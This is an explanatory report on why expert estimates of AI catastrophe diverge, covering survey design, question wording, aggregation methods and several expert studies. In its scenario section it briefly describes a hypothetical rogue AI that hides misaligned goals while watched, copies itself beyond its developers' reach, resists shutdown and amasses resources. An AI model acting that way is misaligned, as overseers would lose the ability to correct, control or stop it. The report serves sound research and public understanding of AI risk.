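# Why experts disagree about AI catastrophe: estimates for rogue AI, loss of control, AI-enabled pandemics and geopolitical destabilisation

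## What the probabilities refer to and how they are collected

Since at least 2016, researchers have been asking people who work on artificial intelligence how likely the technology is to lead to disaster. The estimates, nicknamed p(doom), vary unusually widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two well-informed groups who spent eight weeks in 2023 reading and arguing with each other about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other.

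Such estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped set off an online panic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The most widely circulated figures are personal estimates, which make poor data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as about 50%. Many of the people on such lists never gave a time frame, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Some also use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of human power.

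Organised studies at least use set wording for their questions. Some are one-off surveys of researchers, and others are panels that question the same people every few months. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and persuasive argument. The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's case and look for evidence that would change minds.

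### Four scenarios that share links

A rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend and resists correction. In the usual scenario, a company trains a very capable system, and training gives it goals that differ from the intended ones, a mismatch researchers call misalignment. The system behaves well while people are watching. Later it copies itself to computers outside the company's reach, blocks attempts to shut it down, and gathers money, computing power or weapons until nobody can stop it.

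Loss of control includes rogue AI, but also a slower process in which no AI system rebels. In this scenario, firms and governments hand decisions to AI systems because competitors who do so move faster. The managers and officials who used to make those decisions lose the skill and authority to make them, and eventually no one can take the decisions back.

An AI-enabled pandemic is one that people cause, through malice or carelessness, with help from AI. In the malicious case, someone who lacks the training to make a dangerous pathogen makes one with an AI system's help and releases it, and the disease spreads faster than vaccines and quarantine can contain it. A laboratory accident also counts if AI contributed materially to the work.

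Geopolitical destabilisation covers cases where one state seems about to gain a decisive lead in AI and its rival speeds up its own AI development, skips safety tests, or attacks before the lead becomes permanent. It also covers cases where a government or a small group uses AI for surveillance and repression until nobody can remove them from power.

These risks are hard to separate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, distinguishes people weaponising AI from people losing control of it, but then describes a rogue system that develops biological weapons for malicious people, which is both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and some of these also overlap. AI help with making a bioweapon fits both the category for weapons and cyberattacks and the one for dangerous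 capabilities. A third category, competitive dynamics, describes a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so a forecaster who expects a race has a reason to expect loss of control as well.

Adding the probabilities of separate scenarios can overstate the overall risk, because the same event can count under more than one. If someone gives a 5% chance to a rogue AI catastrophe and 3% to an AI-enabled pandemic, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 8%, depending on how likely it is that a rogue AI would cause the pandemic.

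### What an estimate depends on

Experts' probabilities depend on how much harm the question specifies. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of forecasters, answered questions about two very different levels of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 5% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, even assuming rapid AI progress.

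Readers can't infer the threshold from the word "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues use "catastrophic" for more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. One million deaths is far below ten percent of humanity, which is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their three criteria may not be equally severe, since the harm from a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million. They add that some experts may have considered only one kind of harm.

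Rosenberg and colleagues use an even stricter definition. They count an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity goes extinct, or if world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a growing economy would not qualify. When the researchers asked instead about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The higher estimate was 32 times the lower, compared with about 167 times for existential catastrophe. The threshold therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a large gap remains.

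The probability also depends on the time horizon. A longer period includes the shorter one, so the probability can only stay level or rise. In LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, the experts' median probability that 10% of humanity dies rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. By the same logic, the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, treats a 5% chance within a hundred years as a minimum for all time. Comparisons between estimates often ignore the time horizon. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate ran only to 2070 and covered one type of scenario, while the philosopher Toby Ord considered a longer period.

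Opposing groups' forecasts can also be much closer over a longer horizon. The 2023 groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low average well-being. The sceptical group's median rose from 7.6% for the period before 2100 to 30% for the next thousand years, while the more worried group's rose from 35% to 40%.

Forecasters also have to decide when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI. Two governments might start a war for reasons unrelated to AI but use AI systems to pick the targets, or a scientist might use a chatbot to plan an experiment from which a virus escapes because of a faulty door seal. Some of LEAP's forecasters wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others rejected that premise and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks. Two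 people who expect the same events over the coming century could therefore report different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

Many estimates also carry an assumption. LEAP asked for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. If AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100. If by then AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. Neither is an overall estimate. To get one, a forecaster weights each conditional probability by the chance of its condition:

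P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid)

Suppose a forecaster accepts both medians and assumes, for simplicity, that progress will be either rapid or slow. If they think the two are equally likely, their overall risk estimate is 6%. If they give rapid progress only a one in ten chance, it is 2.8%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario would be and still differ by about a factor of two on the overall risk.

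### Beliefs without a track record

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which a person would be willing to bet. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of the days with that forecast, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Hinton told CNN, according to Axios, that anyone who produces such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

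Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate was better. A forecaster who put the risk at 20% gave that outcome an 80% chance, while one who put it at 0.12% gave it a 99.88% chance. The outcome would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.25. Someone who initially thought either estimate equally likely to be the better one would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

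Forecasters' past accuracy on other questions gives some help in judging these estimates. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most research on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and in one long-running competition the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, which found that on some types of question experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation, though they were much less accurate than over short periods. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over 75 years.

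A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes it more puzzling than it may seem that people hold different probabilities, even if the numbers are only beliefs. It applies to two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence, and then update correctly on different evidence. If each knows the other's resulting probability, knows that the other knows, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* presents the theorem along with reasons to doubt that it fits real disputes, chiefly that people may not share a prior. A gap that hardly closes after eight weeks of exchange therefore suggests that the two sides started from different assumptions, or that they don't regard each other as fully reliable reasoners.

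### Averages, odds and ratios

A study has to combine many answers into one headline figure, and the choice of method can change that figure greatly. If nine people answer 0.1% and two answer 50%, the median (the middle answer when all eleven are put in order) is 0.1%, but the mean is about 9.2%.

A third method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't: p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The geometric mean of odds multiplies all eleven odds together and takes the eleventh root:

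(1/999)^(9/11) × 1^(2/11) ≈ 0.0035

That converts back to a probability of about 0.35%, or one in 285. The same eleven people have also produced "one in a thousand" and "almost one in ten".

Each method has a weakness. The median would not move if the two worried people went from 50% to 99%. The mean depends almost entirely on those two, who supply 9.1 of its 9.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds gives weight to orders of magnitude, so one person's extremely small estimate can drag it down, and an answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the eleven is right and has no idea which. However, *Support for Geometric Pooling* discusses a proof that, outside trivial cases, averaging probabilities cannot match what an ideal reasoner would conclude by treating everyone's estimate as evidence. That proof assumes a common prior, which is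 in doubt here. The mean and median also differ in real surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean chance of extinction within a hundred years was 14.4%, and the medians for its three versions of the extinction question were 5% or 10%.

Odds also help in comparing two people's estimates, because differences in percentage points can hide disagreement among small numbers. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.001% are less than a tenth of a point apart, but the first is a hundred times the second, and a government could justify far more spending on prevention if it believed the first. For someone counting expected deaths, the difference in points is what matters, and between 20% and 0.12% it is about 20 points.

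Another reason to use ratios is that, under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds. The multiplier is how many times as likely the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is about 1 to 832. To move from the lower estimate to the higher, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

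*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% and Axios gives 99.99%. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but the corresponding odds range from 99:1 to 9,999:1.

### Who counts as an expert

Most of the forecasting studies compare domain experts with superforecasters. Domain experts know a field such as AI or biosecurity, while superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. Hadshar reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks had 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters. In practice the two groups overlap. Two of the eleven sceptics in the 2023 project were domain experts, and several people on the concerned side had strong forecasting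 records.

People disagree about whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to AI risk. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one superforecaster argued that a long, many-step argument probably isn't strong if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had earned those records on geopolitical questions that resolve in months. Others pointed out that the researchers had picked these particular superforecasters for their scepticism. Some of the sceptics acknowledged their limits, including one who wrote about a question on the price of computing power, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here."

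The label "domain expert" is no clearer. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks. The concerned group of 2023 was recruited largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the movement's interest in speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

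Restricting the label "expert" to people who build AI systems would not end the argument. Field found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Field takes this as a sign that a gap in knowledge lowers people's estimates. It could equally be that people who are already worried read the safety literature, while those who find its premise implausible don't bother. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right.

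## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe and other subjects four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third round, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those, 2,778 (15%) responded. Respondents could have published on any AI topic, so the survey is a useful check on studies that recruit people because they know the arguments about AI risk.

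Respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

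This outcome includes a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so it is broader than the one in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable.

Researchers disagreed widely even when answering the same version of the question. On the first version, half answered 5% or less, while a quarter answered at least 19%. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

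Asked separately about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Even among these optimists, almost half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

### How wording changes the answers

The estimates in the table are inconsistent. Catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI are a subset of those that result from advances in AI, which also include cases such as a group deliberately using AI to make a pathogen that wipes out humanity. The narrower event therefore can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

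No respondent saw more than one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But random assignment should produce groups with similar beliefs, so their averages should be in the right order, apart from chance. Given the spread of answers, chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round had the same reversal in a much smaller sample, with means of 20.5% and 15.7% and medians of 10% and 5%.

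One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because the detail makes the story easier to imagine. A question that mentions loss of control gives respondents a mechanism for extinction, while one that mentions only "AI advances" leaves them to think of their own. Some respondents may also have misread the narrower question as asking how likely advanced AI is to destroy us if we can't control it, in which case a higher answer would be coherent.

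The doubled median probably exaggerates how much the wording mattered. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many responses are exactly 5% or 10%. On the control version, 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%. On the other two versions, the share was between 41% and 50%. A few respondents in every hundred can therefore move the median from one round number to the next.

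Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ by about 70 years. On the question about tasks, people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

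In the most extreme example, Grace and colleagues report that the Forecasting Research Institute, in a related study, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The much lower answers came from people who had seen example odds of improbable events. A percentage scale may encourage people to write 1% or 5% when they mean "very unlikely", while a comparison with a lightning strike might lead the same person to write one in a million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might limit this effect. They also found that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, which makes it less likely that researchers' estimates would fall that far. But they did not test the effect on researchers, so it's hard to know how firmly a researcher who answered 5% would reject 0.1%.

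### The fourth round, from December 2024

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the most recent round, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

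On the general question about future AI advances, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is a better guide to how far opinion moved, because the median easily jumps between round numbers. Each round also used a new sample, so some of the change may reflect who answered. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

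Researchers' estimates of risk have not closely followed their expectations about the speed of AI progress. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their mean risk estimate on the general question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median didn't change. By the 2024 round, the date had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the median risk estimate had doubled. If researchers mainly worried about AI because they expected it soon, the 13-year shift should have raised their risk estimates more than the five-year shift did.

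Respondents gave high estimates of risk but disagreed about what to do about it. In the 2024 round, 34% said a faster pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the current pace.

These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. The sample is small, and "plausible" could mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another, so the poll can't show whether estimates have risen since 2024.

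### Researchers who didn't answer

In both recent rounds, at least 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the published figures overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the subject only vaguely in its 2023 invitations. It also paid respondents $50, after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate. Payment can attract people with no particular interest in the topic, who might otherwise not respond.

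AI Impacts also looked up demographic details to compare respondents with people who hadn't answered, and Grace and colleagues found no bias large enough to change the results much. But this comparison can't show whether researchers worried about extinction were more likely to respond than unworried researchers of the same age, in the same country and with similar careers.

The missing answers could change the result substantially. Suppose 45% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only half that share of non-respondents would. With a 15% response rate, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 26%. In the most extreme case, where no non-respondent would give at least 10%, it would be about 7%. Even a strong bias would therefore leave a sizeable minority of worried researchers, but the claim that about half the field gives at least 10% is much less secure.

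Expert surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

Interviews with people from those companies have a stronger selection effect. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released in 2026 by the non-profit Palisade Research. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that the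 series over-represents members of safety teams. The interviews are evidence that some well-placed people hold very high estimates, but not of how common those estimates are among their colleagues.

### Which dangers researchers have in mind

Researchers who give the same probability of extinction may fear different things, such as rogue AI, war or an engineered virus. In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69% and 72% thought the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

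Researchers were therefore close to evenly divided on rogue AI, while a clear majority worried about misuse by terrorists and governments. Similarly, in 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. That trait is central to most accounts of how an AI system could go rogue.

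However, the ratings of concern are not probabilities. Grace and colleagues point out that a person might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Someone could worry greatly about an engineered virus that kills a million people and still think extinction almost impossible.

Researchers also answer differently when a survey doesn't suggest an answer. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still think more often about fraud or unemployment. But it suggests that many of the researchers who gave AI Impacts their estimates had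 not been thinking much about extinction before being asked.

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several routes to it, including takeover by misaligned systems, war and misuse. The respondents disagreed considerably about which routes were the most likely. Researchers can disagree in this way even when they give the same estimate of the overall risk. If two researchers both put it at 10%, but one assigns four fifths of it to rogue AI and the other one fifth, their estimates for rogue AI are 8% and 2%.

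### Does unfamiliarity explain low estimates?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship programme. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

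Their answers formed two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control if it becomes advanced enough. Safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry.

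If future AI systems have no goals of their own, they can't go rogue by pursuing goals against their developers' wishes. People could still use them as tools to make a pathogen or fight a war. Someone who holds this view could therefore put the probability of rogue AI close to zero and still consider the other dangers serious.

The clusters show which beliefs tend to go together, which is weaker evidence than finding two separate camps of people. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. People's hopes may also influence their technical judgements, or the reverse. Respondents who wanted very capable AI soon gave the off switch an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8.

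Field also asked how well people knew eight technical concepts. 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. 58% knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concluded from comparisons like this one that a gap in knowledge lowers estimates of risk.

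The data support that conclusion only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from the roughly ten safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If their familiarity was one and a half standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred people.

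Respondents may also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so at least 14% accepted something close to the hypothesis despite knowing little or nothing of the term. Respondents were unfamiliar with some terms from outside AI safety too, as more than 40% had equally little familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model in machine learning.

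Self-selection could strengthen the pattern further. Researchers who read the safety literature years ago and dismissed it have little reason to fill in another questionnaire about it. If they stayed away, Field's sample would be missing many informed sceptics, and the link between familiarity and worry would look stronger than it is.

Field's survey did include a small experiment, in which respondents were randomly assigned one of four short texts to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance were keeping estimates low, the warnings should have raised concern, but Field found no significant effect. However, a text that takes less than five minutes to read can't replace months of study, and only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed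 a modest effect.

In the much larger AI Impacts sample from 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The survey paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But it lists a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which would be impossible if 71% of one group had answered above 10%, so the extinction figures are safer to use. Grace and colleagues caution that here, too, respondents may have thought more about the subject because they were already concerned.

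Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference between 5% and 9%, it would not quite double estimates. The gap that remained at the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration was far larger.

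## The MIT and Queensland Delphi study: 272 experts rate 24 risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study of 272 experts. Unlike a one-off survey, it let the experts change their answers after reading one another's reasons. It also covered 24 separate risks, which allows a rough comparison of rogue AI, weapons, racing and concentrated power on a single scale.

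### How the panel worked

The team emailed people it knew from conferences, publications and referrals, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. It also advertised through professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Candidates needed either two years in a relevant job, such as in AI governance or at an AI research lab, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies.

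The team invited 826 people by email or through colleagues, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so participants presumably came through the public form and wider outreach. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Privacy specialists therefore did not have to guess about bioweapons, but the figure for each risk comes from people who work on that risk, some of whom may have chosen their field because it alarmed them.

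In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October, they saw charts of the panel's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. 214 of the 272 experts took part in all three rounds.

### The severity scale and the two scenarios

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how bad they thought the harm would be by September 2030. Someone who expected moderate harm but was unsure might put 5 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

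| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
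| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can reverse |

No level in the financial column covers a loss of $50 billion. The team originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

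Experts filled in the scale twice for each risk. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. As a result, one expert may have had voluntary safety tests in mind and another a licensing law.

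### Results for the risks closest to the four scenarios

The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. The number of raters for each risk includes only those who claimed expertise in it.

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
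| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the paper's text gives only the probability with mitigations, 9%, and the reduction they bring, 8 percentage points. This implies a probability of about 17% without them. The interval appears only in a chart.

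These categories fit the four scenarios imperfectly. The category for AI pursuing its own goals is closest to rogue AI, but it also includes systems that cause harm by following a badly chosen objective and never resist correction. The dangerous capabilities category includes skills a rogue AI would need, such as deception and self-copying, but people could misuse the same skills. No category is limited to pandemics. The one for weapons and cyberattacks combines engineered viruses with malware and autonomous weapons, so a health ministry can't tell from its 21% how much of the danger is biological. War between major powers has no category of its own either, although competitive dynamics covers states racing to build AI.

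The intervals overlap heavily and different people rated each risk, so the order of the table is not a reliable ranking. On average, specialists in rogue AI, misuse and concentrated power gave similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the risk they study.

Mitigations reduced these five probabilities by about 40% to 60%. The drop was largest for competitive dynamics. One panellist thought AI companies could reduce competition among themselves fairly easily, for example by forming a mutual insurer that sets minimum safety standards, but was less sure about rivalry between states. The probability for power centralisation fell least, and another panellist explained that the companies developing AI are often also those best placed to capture its benefits. Some of the differences could arise because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. One expert noticed that their own reductions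 came in round numbers of 5 or 10 points and wondered how much of that was bias.

The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they worked on those risks. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, which came second.

### What experts counted as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it met the threshold for any one kind of harm. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, as would a worldwide loss of privacy or a virus that killed two million people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* includes this definition, but opens with a one-in-five risk that AI will acquire the means to make dangerous weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The panel did not estimate the probability of deaths separately.

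Experts' written comments show that they had very different events in mind when rating the same risk. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert described an AI system that runs laboratory experiments, creates a virus while trying to solve a problem for people, and kills humanity when the virus leaks. Another expected many small AI agents, each told to maximise profit or run a power grid, to cause economic and social damage through separate errors.

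Some experts also disagreed about whether a catastrophe had already happened. One expert on cyberattacks spread the $100 billion threshold over five years, treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and concluded that attacks using AI already cost more than that. An expert who reads the threshold this way could give a high probability based on current losses, while one who reads it as a single enormous attack would need to forecast an event without precedent.

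The scale also had no rule on whether to subtract AI's benefits. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion in lost wages would count as a catastrophe under the rules, even if society as a whole were better off. Another asked whether the harm should be measured against a world without AI. If a flawed medical algorithm leads to deaths but the realistic alternative is a test that many patients can't afford, the choice of comparison could change the rating completely.

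### How much individuals disagreed

The interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much that average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how widely the experts' opinions ranged. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the panel's own answers, worked out the mean of each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of those means. A larger panel would narrow the interval even if its members disagreed just as much.

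The paper and its supplement don't give a figure for the spread among individuals, although the raw data are public. The interval's width does allow a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean:

standard deviation ≈ (width of interval ÷ 3.92) × √(number of raters)

For dangerous capabilities, this is (9.5 ÷ 3.92) × √120, or about 27 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 29 points for weapons and cyberattacks, 29 for power centralisation and 20 for competitive dynamics. These figures assume that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk rated it, and would be somewhat lower if some didn't.

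Nobody can answer below zero, so a standard deviation of 27 points around a mean of 21.5% suggests that many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. For example, if four fifths of the raters had answered 8% and one fifth 75%, the mean and interval would be almost exactly those in the table. The actual answers were surely more varied, but the typical specialist may well have given dangerous capabilities much less than a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

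Experts' overall expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The most disputed risks included misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement to these risks having no historical record to base estimates on, unlike cybercrime, for example.

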